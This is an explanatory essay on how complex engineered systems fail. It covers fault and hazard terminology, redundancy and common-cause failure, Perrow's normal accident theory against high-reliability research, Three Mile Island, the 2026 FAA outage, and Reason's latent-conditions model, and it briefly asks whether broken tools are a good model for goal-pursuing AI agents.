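# How complex engineered systems fail, and whether broken tools are a good model for systems that pursue goals

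## What it means for a tool or a system to fail

In engineering, a failure is an event in which a part or a whole system stops doing what its specification requires. Reliability engineers study how often failures happen and how to make them rarer. Safety engineers study how reactors, aircraft, chemical plants and software services injure people or destroy property, and how to prevent it. The two subjects overlap, and engineers have often treated them as one. Large accidents, such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, have drawn the most attention, and researchers still dispute how to explain them. Some hold that in certain systems, accidents caused by several interacting failures ("system accidents") are unavoidable.

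Similar questions now arise about AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a task. An agent that goes wrong can be compared to a broken tool. A broken drill drills badly or not at all, has no intention of harming anyone, and stays still while someone repairs it. How far the comparison holds for a system that pursues goals depends partly on what "breaking" means, and engineers have more exact terms for this than everyday language does.

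### Faults, failures, hazards and accidents

A flaw in the casting of a cooling system's valve is a fault. If one day the valve no longer closes on command, it has failed, and the way it failed, stuck open, is its failure mode. (Stuck closed would be another, with different consequences.) If coolant then drains out through the open valve, the system is in a state that can lead to harm under some conditions, which is called a hazard. It becomes an accident only if harm follows, for example if the plant overheats and burns a worker.

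A fault can exist without causing an error, and an error can occur without causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as an incorrect state of the system. It calls a fault active when it produces an error and dormant when it currently has no effect. Many errors never affect the system's external behavior, so users see no failure.

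Standard sources define "fault" differently. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the cause of an error, which may lead to a failure. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a state of inability that results from a failure or from an earlier deficiency in design or manufacture. This nearly reverses the order of cause and effect. The first definition, which comes from computing, is more useful for software because a defect can remain in a program for years before any input triggers it.

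A more substantial disagreement concerns bad specifications, where a part does exactly what its designers asked for but they asked for the wrong thing. Avižienis and colleagues count the result as a failure because the service does not fulfil the system's purpose. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, holds that a part that satisfies its requirements has not failed, however bad the outcome. One of her examples is a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked as well as their design allowed, but that was not enough to prevent the collision. Leveson's narrower usage is more useful because it separates whether anything broke from whether anyone was harmed. It also allows for her view that accidents can happen without any failed part.

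Definitions of hazard differ mainly in breadth. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of slides on a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. The US military's standard, quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, defines it more broadly as any real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. Thomas's definition suits designers better because it focuses on the state of the system, which they can change. For example, designers can't prevent thunderstorms, but they can help keep an aircraft out of them.

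### Reliability and safety

*Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over a given period and under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is safe even if poor wiring makes it unreliable, because each break only stops trains unnecessarily. Engineers call this design fail-safe because the system ends up in a safe state when the part fails.

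Sometimes an engineer has to trade reliability against safety. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, so it is more reliable, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

Safety also depends on the people and setting around a device, so inspecting the device alone cannot establish it. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson compares firing a gun in a large deserted area with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it in the mall is more likely to hurt someone.

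### How engineers analyse failure

Failure mode and effects analysis works from the parts of a system up to the whole. Analysts list the components and every way each could fail, then trace how each failure would affect the component itself, the assembly around it and the whole system. They rate how severe and how likely the final effect is, consider how the failure could be detected, and change the design where the risk is too high. NASA, whose guidance extends the method from hardware to software, gives stuck valves, broken sensors and out-of-range data values as typical failure modes. It also acknowledges that the work is tedious and depends on what the analyst knows; the analysis leaves out any failure mode that nobody thought of.

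A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one event that everyone wants to avoid, such as "no cooling water reaches the reactor", and asks what could cause it. The branches meet at OR gates, where any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, and AND gates, where all of them must happen. If two backup pumps feed a single outlet valve, cooling stops if the valve jams shut OR if pump A AND pump B fail. The analyst can calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the events at the bottom by multiplying at AND gates, which is valid only if the events are independent, and adding at OR gates, which is approximately correct if the probabilities are small.

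AND gates explain the appeal of redundancy, which means installing more parts than the job needs. Suppose each of the two pumps fails to start with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures come from a cause that disables both pumps at once, such as a flood or a mistake in the maintenance procedure for that model. Shared causes alone then take out the pair with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining, separate failures add (0.9 × 0.001)², or about 0.0000008, which hardly matters. The total is about 0.0001, a hundred times the figure for independent pumps.

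In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components, so adding more backups does little to prevent it. If three pumps each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion times. If a tenth of failures strike all three, they will fail together about once in ten thousand times, and adding more pumps will barely change that. Under a sample ground rule in NASA's guidance, analysts treat a combination of three component failures as not credible, even for catastrophic hazards. That is reasonable only if the failures don't share a cause.

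The calculation above uses the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures with a shared cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) recommends this model only where data are scarce or a simple approach is enough, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the entire group. The commission's own plant models use a more detailed method, which estimates from past events how often a failure disables two parts of a group, how often three, and so on.

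The tenth used in the example is a round number, and it is high for pumps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that in US nuclear plants, about 1% of the failures to start among paired motor-driven pumps affect both. At 1%, the pair in the example fails with a probability of about 0.000011, still eleven times the independent figure. The share varies by cause and is about 3.5% for environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperatures. Common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Even so, the NRC has concluded from operating experience that they contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. Where engineers have already made independent double failures very unlikely, shared causes account for much of the remaining chance of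 failure.

Another drawback of redundancy is that something has to manage the spare parts. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), cites an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control system to protect against software errors. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the program added to manage the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. One aircraft proves little about redundancy in general, but we can expect redundancy to help less with software than with pumps, because an identical copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

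### From tools to systems that pursue goals

A hammer has no information about the nail. The person swinging it supplies the purpose, watches the result and corrects the aim. A thermostat does some of this work itself. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer without anyone deciding that it should. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM describes the general pattern. A controller compares the present state of a process with its goals and sends a signal to an actuator, here the boiler. Sensors then report the new state, and the cycle repeats. The controller can be a person or a machine.

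A thermostat has only one kind of response, which its designers fixed in advance. A goal-pursuing system selects actions by how much they are expected to contribute to some outcome, and adjusts when something blocks it. A car's route planner does a little of this when it finds a way around a closed road. An AI agent assigned to repair a program can do much more. It can read files, try a change, check the result, and take a different approach if the first one is blocked. The thermostat, route planner and agent differ in degree, according to how many actions each can choose among and how much of the world its predictions cover. Those predictions may or may not include the people who maintain the system.

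People disagree about where present AI belongs on this scale. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that AI is a tool, because agency requires forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on oneself, and machines currently have none of these. The essay replies to the historian Yuval Harari, who argues that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Much of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Margaryan uses a demanding definition to support an argument about who should set the purposes. A system could lack intention and self-reflection in that sense and still choose among actions by their likely results, which is all that "goal-pursuing" requires. Calling AI a tool also doesn't settle how it behaves when it goes wrong.

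### The broken-tool analogy

The broken-tool analogy is the idea that a goal-pursuing system that goes wrong will behave like a tool that breaks. It contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- breaking costs a system its abilities;
- nothing in the system selects the harm;
- a broken system does not work against its repair.

Electropedia defines failure as the loss of ability to perform as required. A hammer with a loose head drives nails badly, and a car with a worn clutch struggles on hills. Losing ability often limits the damage a tool can do, since a car that will not start cannot run anyone over. But a system can also fail to perform as required while keeping all its power, as when a car's accelerator jams down and the car no longer slows on command.

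Software fits the claim less well. As NASA points out, software does not wear out; it either works or already contains a defect that nobody knows about. Electropedia's *failure* (2020) defines the term as the end of an item's ability to perform a function, and a note excludes items consisting only of software. A defective program may have lost no ability and may be doing what it always did, in a situation where that is the wrong thing to do.

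When a car's brakes fail, the car hits whatever is in its path, and no mechanism inside it chooses between a cyclist and a wall. The harm can still follow a pattern. Brakes overheat on long descents, so brake failures are probably more common on mountain roads, but heat and gradient produce that pattern, not any ranking of outcomes inside the car. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of AI. It places AI's failures alongside those of earlier complex systems and rejects talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because in its account risk arises from how components, people and organisations interact. Kroll, Smart and colleagues would not accept the whole analogy, since they also stress that many accidents happen while everything works as intended.

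A car under repair does not adapt to what the mechanic tries. A seized bolt may resist the wrench, but it resists the next tool in the same way. Engineering practice largely takes this for granted. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from a system's built-in fault tolerance by the participation of an external agent, such as a repairer or a piece of test equipment. Their taxonomy includes opponents, but it places them in the system's surroundings, as intruders (hackers, vandals and malicious software).

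Some of the three claims can be true without the others, even for systems much simpler than an AI agent. A thermostat whose sensor reads five degrees low overheats the house, though its ability to run the boiler is intact and it does not select harm. If the owner opens a window to cool the room, the thermostat counteracts this by calling for more heat, but it does nothing to prevent the owner from switching it off.

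## The dispute over whether accidents in complex systems are unavoidable

A nuclear plant has thousands of parts, and a few small failures can combine into a situation that nobody in the control room recognises. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, concluded from the accident at Three Mile Island that some systems will sooner or later produce such combinations, however carefully people run them. The resulting accidents can be rare, but Perrow calls them normal because they are an inescapable part of the system, as he explains in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article on this "normal accident theory".

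A group of researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They pointed to organisations that had run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, and tried to work out how those organisations did it.

### Three Mile Island

In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water, the coolant, then passes through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply called feedwater. The feedwater turns to steam and drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the coolant's pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high.

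At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the plant's second reactor at 97% of full power, the feedwater pumps stopped. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air system that worked the valves of some purifying equipment, as it had at least twice before. Without feedwater, the steam generators could not carry heat away. The coolant grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as before, which had to be removed.

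Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But coolant was pouring out through it, and in the first 100 minutes the reactor lost 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its supply.

Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights showing that the valves were closed, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The staff found and opened the valves after eight minutes. Investigators later judged that the delay added to the confusion but had no other significant effect on the outcome. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and Craig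 Faust, one of the operators, recalled wanting to throw away the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information.

The most damaging decision, to cut the flow of emergency cooling water, looked sensible from inside the control room. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor had no gauge for the water over its core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. It rose at first because the coolant expanded as it warmed, and later because steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began to inject about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, since pressure is then hard to control. So they shut down one pump and cut the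 other to less than 100 gallons a minute, while the core was losing its water.

One clue was that pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose, a combination the plant's technical superintendent had never seen. The pipe below the relief valve also reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the shift supervisor discounted the reading because a slight leak had kept that pipe hot for some time before the accident. At 4:11 an alarm also signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building.

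The staff closed a backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak. Perrow credits someone who had just arrived, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. Over half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above normal, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

Perrow counts four failures: the loss of feedwater, the blocked emergency lines, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow sums this up in the book *Normal Accidents* as "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a line quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019).

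The most important fact for the broken-tool analogy is that the emergency pumps worked. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the plant's owner. The reactor kept much of its ability to protect itself, but the operators switched that ability off because they misunderstood what was happening. The analogy does well on the other two claims, since nothing in the plant selected the harm or worked against the people trying to stop it, who were slow because they did not understand the problem.

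### Complexity and coupling

Perrow used two properties of systems to generalise from Three Mile Island. The first, interactive complexity, is the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. It grows when parts sit close together, depend on a shared supply, feed back on one another, or can only be observed indirectly. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another links stages that might otherwise be independent. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle holds up the stations after it, but it won't interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end.

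Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and the only spares and substitutes are those the designers provided. Universities are the standard example of loose coupling. If a lecturer falls ill, someone else can take the class, or it can be postponed for a week.

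The two properties vary independently, so Perrow set them out as a grid. Some of his placements are:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, continuous production of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, post offices | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

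Perrow expected system accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity produces combinations of events that nobody foresaw and tight coupling leaves no time to work them out. A dam is dangerous and tightly coupled, so once part of it gives way nobody may be able to save the rest, but it is simple enough for engineers to understand what happened. A university is complex, and strange combinations of events happen there all the time, but it is loosely coupled and they rarely hurt anyone. Where a complex, tightly coupled system could also kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate a large area, Perrow argued that society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

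Perrow thought better management would not be enough, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. A tightly coupled system needs central control, since the process moves fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole of it. But when a system is also complex, the people next to the equipment need discretion, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow thought it would be difficult and perhaps impossible for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Risky systems mostly leaned towards central control, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers.

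Adding safety devices may not help either, because each device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. Perrow's best-known example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that its builders had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The misleading light at Three Mile Island also belonged to a newly installed safety device. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who developed the theory further, added that backups can change how people behave. Workers may take less care if they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and managers may use the extra margin to run the system faster.

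*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how a backup part gave managers false confidence before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's booster joints had a second rubber seal behind the first, which persuaded the people deciding on the launch that the shuttle would survive the cold even if the first seal failed. But the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

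### The high-reliability reply

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, soon joined by Karl Weick from the University of Texas, began to study organisations that seemed likely to fail disastrously but had not. As Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they began with the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They relied on intensive case studies because they thought formal interviews and questionnaires would be of little use when they did not yet know what to ask.

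They found that in routine operations, decisions followed the hierarchy. When the pace rose or an emergency began, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. Senior managers watched, and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong. If this account is right, an organisation can avoid Perrow's dilemma by switching between central control and local discretion as conditions change.

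The researchers also credited continuous training and several kinds of redundancy. The training taught people to recognise hazards and to trust one another. On carriers, a second crew member watched what the first was doing, and the ships used twenty different communication devices, from radios to phones powered by the speaker's voice, so that an urgent message had more than one way to get through. Weick and others later put more weight on habits of mind, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations. Roberts, too, holds that technology and backups alone do not explain the record of these organisations.

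Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that most of this evidence comes from the wrong kind of system. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors with limited contact between them. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. La Porte himself, writing with Paula Consolini, described organisations with nearly full technical knowledge of their work. A system that its operators understand that well is not interactively complex in Perrow's sense.

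The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, though some had backups. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in place that allowed flights despite unresolved problems. Dulac and colleagues say that telling such an organisation to put safety first is not much help, because an agency that always did so would never launch. The carriers faced less conflict between safety and their mission while the researchers were watching, since peacetime exercises are largely meant to launch and land aircraft safely.

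The objection works well for air traffic control and aircraft carriers, but not for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Dulac and colleagues leave the plant off their list of the organisations studied, and Perrow's grid clearly places nuclear plants among the systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. If good practices kept Diablo Canyon safe, they did so in the kind of system where Perrow thought such practices could not be relied on.

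However, one plant's clean record is weak evidence. The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). In that time, three accidents have severely damaged five cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years. Diablo Canyon has two reactors, so forty years of operation amounts to 80 reactor-years. At the average rate, the chance of severe core damage in that time is about 80/4,000, or 2%, so a plant with ordinary practices would have about a 98% chance of an equally clean record.

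Roberts acknowledges that most high-reliability research picks organisations that look reliable and then describes what they do, so it cannot show that less reliable organisations do anything different. Researchers also disagree about which organisations qualify as highly reliable. Roberts once proposed including any organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation could pass this test, because governments would shut down one that could not. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and they note that the accident rate is relatively high for aircraft carrier landings, the favourite example of high-reliability researchers.

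### How many accidents fit the theory

The same three reactor accidents provide a test of Perrow's theory. With somewhat over 400 reactors in operation, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is roughly one every 15 years, which is often enough to worry about. Including smaller events, such as the partial melting at Fermi, would raise the rate. But Perrow's theory concerns system accidents, in which small failures interact in surprising ways. He classes Chernobyl as avoidable, the result of large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supplies for several reactors at once, which looks more like a common-cause failure. Only Three Mile Island is clearly a system accident, so the count supports Perrow's concern about nuclear power better than it supports his explanation.

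The sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes this a general objection in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its terms poorly, and is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow largely concedes the point about scope. In *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that Challenger, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez and the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people in India in 1984, were not true system accidents either. He considers accidents from component failure far more common, and preventable. In his view, they persist because of pressure to produce, because investigators have an interest in blaming operators, and because the public bears much of the cost.

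Bhopal led Perrow to extend the theory from accidents to catastrophes. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a similar disaster for decades, yet there had been only one. The US government later counted 17 releases in American plants over 20 years that had comparable potential for disaster. They did not become disasters because other conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind or a large population nearby that had no warning. A plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there and many of the townspeople were out shopping. Similar releases can kill thousands or nobody, depending on conditions unrelated to the fault, which is good evidence for the claim that nothing in a broken system selects the harm.

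Even Three Mile Island may not have been a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, weighs Perrow's claim that some major accidents are inevitable for technological reasons against the explanation that management failed. There is considerable evidence for the management explanation. The leak that probably stopped the feedwater pumps was a repeat of an earlier problem, and the accident might never have begun if the company had fixed that problem. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations and reported that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called for fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes.

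Perrow replies that almost any accident looks preventable afterwards. In August 1985, about eight months after Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, also leaked toxic gas. Federal safety inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before. After the leak they returned, found "an accident waiting [to] happen", and fined the company. Perrow also points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them without checking how many plants have both and run without trouble.

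That warning about hindsight is fair, but it does not answer the point about the repeated leak, which the plant's staff had seen before 28 March without any surprising interaction to reveal it. Perrow's account is strongest on a narrower claim, that once the failures had combined, operators with that training and those instruments were likely to misread them. He was also right that the remedy had to go beyond the operators. After the accident the NRC changed instruments and equipment as well as training, though Perrow's 1981 paper, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, called the industry's first improvements useful but minor.

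### Whether the theory can be tested

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's grid with the safety records of different industries. If complexity and tight coupling make accidents likely, systems with both should have the most accidents. Yet in over 60 years nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon, and commercial aircraft crash very rarely. Mining, refining and chemical production have much worse records.

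Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Leveson and colleagues treat chemical plants as part of manufacturing, which Perrow placed low on the grid, but he listed chemical plants separately, among the most accident-prone systems, so he would expect their poor safety record. He could also say that his theory predicts system accidents, not accidents in general, so a mine that loses many workers to rockfalls doesn't test it. Safe airliners are a bigger problem for his theory. He allows that air travel has become about as safe as anything risky can be, and says that systems often become more linear or more loosely coupled over time. That may be true, but it makes the grid less useful for predicting which industries are dangerous.

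Perrow himself raised another difficulty in a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, where he warned that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the grid fits the accident record because he used that record to draw it. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two further obstacles to disproving the theory. A long period without a system accident doesn't rule out a future one, and an analyst can often redraw the boundary of "the system" so that an event does or does not count as a system accident.

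A fair test would measure complexity and coupling in individual plants, without looking at their accident records, and then check whether the plants that score higher have more accidents. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker attempted something close to this for the petroleum industry in 1999, and Wolf extended the work to petrochemical plants and refineries. Perrow, who is not a neutral judge of his own theory, reports that their study supports and even extends it. The design improves on the grid because it compares plants within one industry, which have broadly similar hazards, and does not assume that they are all equally complex. A positive result would still show only that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, which Leveson and colleagues accept, and not that accidents are unavoidable.

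In 1993, Sagan compared how well the two theories explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system. The high-reliability theory did worse. Training was often ineffective, units drew the wrong lessons from accidents or none at all, and the interests of particular groups and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan concluded that large organisations are limited in what they can notice and process, and that risky systems magnify these limits.

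Leveson and colleagues admire Sagan's collection but think it can be read either way. In each near miss, something went badly wrong, but something also prevented a detonation. Deciding whether that was luck or good defences would require knowing how close each event came to a detonation, which the available records don't show. Sagan's evidence is stronger against the more specific claim that dangerous organisations reliably learn from their mistakes. If an organisation with so much at stake often failed to learn, high-reliability practices are harder to establish and maintain than the best cases suggest.

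### Whether redundancy is the only remedy

Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable depends on the idea that making a complex system safer means adding to it, which makes it more complex. Dulac and colleagues accept his criticism of redundancy but say redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or give two plugs different shapes so nobody can swap them. These measures often make the system simpler. Engineers can also provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink.

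Dulac and colleagues are not quite right that redundancy is the only engineering solution Perrow considered. *Accidents, Normal* also recommends redesign and decoupling. For example, it says there is no engineering need to store spent fuel in pools on top of nuclear plants, where a loss of power could cause a second disaster. Dulac and colleagues themselves credit Perrow with showing designers what to reduce.

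So the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, and they now differ largely over giving up efficiency for safety. Complex, tightly coupled designs are common because they are efficient. Perrow notes that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. American companies scaled up a small naval design to get more power from it. Perrow doubted that companies and governments would give up such efficiency, while Dulac and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off that engineers can inform and society has to make. Leveson's own theory, which explains accidents as failures of control, develops this more hopeful view.

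On this evidence, "unavoidable" is too strong a word for accidents across whole industries. A particular design may make certain accidents very hard to prevent, and the people running it may have little chance of recognising one in time. But someone chose that design, and a simpler one was often available, though with trade-offs.

### The outages of November 2026

The argument about safety measures that cause trouble came up again in November 2026, when several large computer systems failed within a week. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. On 13 November a network problem led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures across the United States, and over the next four days JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had failures.

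Some outages came from attempts to make systems safer. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that organisations were racing to patch AI-discovered flaws before hackers could use them. AI had recently helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the urgent patching that followed, and that this had happened at the National Security Agency. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, but did not specify what the fix was for.

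The government said there was no sign of a link between the outages, and the organisations affected reported no evidence of a cyberattack. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) lists a different explanation for almost every case, from a software bug at JPMorgan to a botched internal update at Apple. The week therefore was not one large system accident. Perrow noticed something similar at the start of 2000, when many computers failed but the failures stayed separate. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than people had feared. Hurried patching could still have contributed to several of the outages without any of them affecting another, but a shared cause is a different problem from the one Perrow described.

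The FAA's failure, taken by itself, fits the theory much better. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper lines to fibre. The technician did not know that the new fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified that the technician eventually forced the installation through (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line that spread across the network. L3Harris also blamed an incompatibility between two types of router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). These findings are preliminary.

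Older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The problem reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Technicians had done the same kind of job thousands of times without such problems. System accidents arise from combinations like this one of a hidden fault, two devices that did not work well together and a backup line that spread the disturbance.

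But Hopkins's objection also applies here. Bedford told Congress that a router problem had caused a similar outage in 2009, and that the agency had then introduced safeguards for network changes. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* quotes him as saying he did not think those safeguards had been effective. As with the leaking air lines at Three Mile Island, people had seen an earlier version of the problem but had not prevented the next one.

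The episode also complicates the use of air traffic control as an example of loose coupling. The airspace is loosely coupled because controllers keep aircraft apart and can hold them on the ground, but the communications network was coupled tightly enough for one installation in Arkansas to disrupt most of the country. The loose coupling of the airspace limited the damage. Some radio and radar continued to work, urgent medical and military flights still flew, and the FAA could keep other aircraft at the gate for more than four hours while engineers stabilised the network. Reactor operators cannot pause in this way, because the core keeps producing heat while they diagnose the problem.

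## The view that accidents are failures of control, not of parts

A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had been added, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low starting rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

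Leveson uses this accident to show that a disaster can happen without any part failing. The alarm, the valves and the program all met their specifications, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the release. The plant needed a rule that cooling water must always flow before the catalyst does, and some way to enforce it.

Leveson's view that accidents come from weak or missing control grew out of work by James Reason, a psychologist at Manchester, and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer. Both wanted to know how operators ended up in situations where one ordinary mistake could cause a catastrophe.

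### Latent conditions and layers of defence

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The crew's oversight was an active failure, Reason's (1990) term in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* for a failure with an immediate bad effect. The crew was also overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing it to keep to a tight schedule. These were latent conditions, weaknesses from design or management that go unnoticed until other events expose them. Reason argues that operators mostly trigger accidents for which other people have created the conditions.

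Reason pictured an organisation as a series of planes, one behind another: senior decision makers, line managers, the condition of the staff and equipment, the work itself, and the defences that should catch mistakes. Every plane has gaps, and an accident happens only when the gaps line up to leave a path through all the planes. This later became famous as the Swiss cheese model, with the planes as slices and the gaps as holes.

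Reason's figures come from nuclear power. In 1985 an industry institute analysed 180 reports of significant events and identified 387 root causes. By Reason's count, people were responsible for at least 92% of these causes, including errors in design and manufacture, but operators initiated only about 8%. The 8% appears to include only failures to follow procedures, so also blaming operators for gaps in their knowledge would raise it. Still, the largest group of human performance problems, at 43%, was deficient procedures or documents, which usually come from someone other than the operator.

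Reason also explains why managers let gaps develop. They get quick, clear feedback about production, but when safety measures work, nothing happens. Money spent on safety therefore seems to buy little until there is an accident.

One objection to the Swiss cheese picture is that it treats the holes as random, when the same cause can weaken several defences, just as it can weaken several backup pumps. If four defences each have a hole on one day in ten, independently, the holes line up about once in 27 years. If a budget cut raises the figure to three days in ten for all four, they line up about once every four months.

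The objection applies to the picture more than to Reason's text, which describes how pressure for production affects every level of an organisation. But neither explains in much detail how the gaps grow over time.

### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

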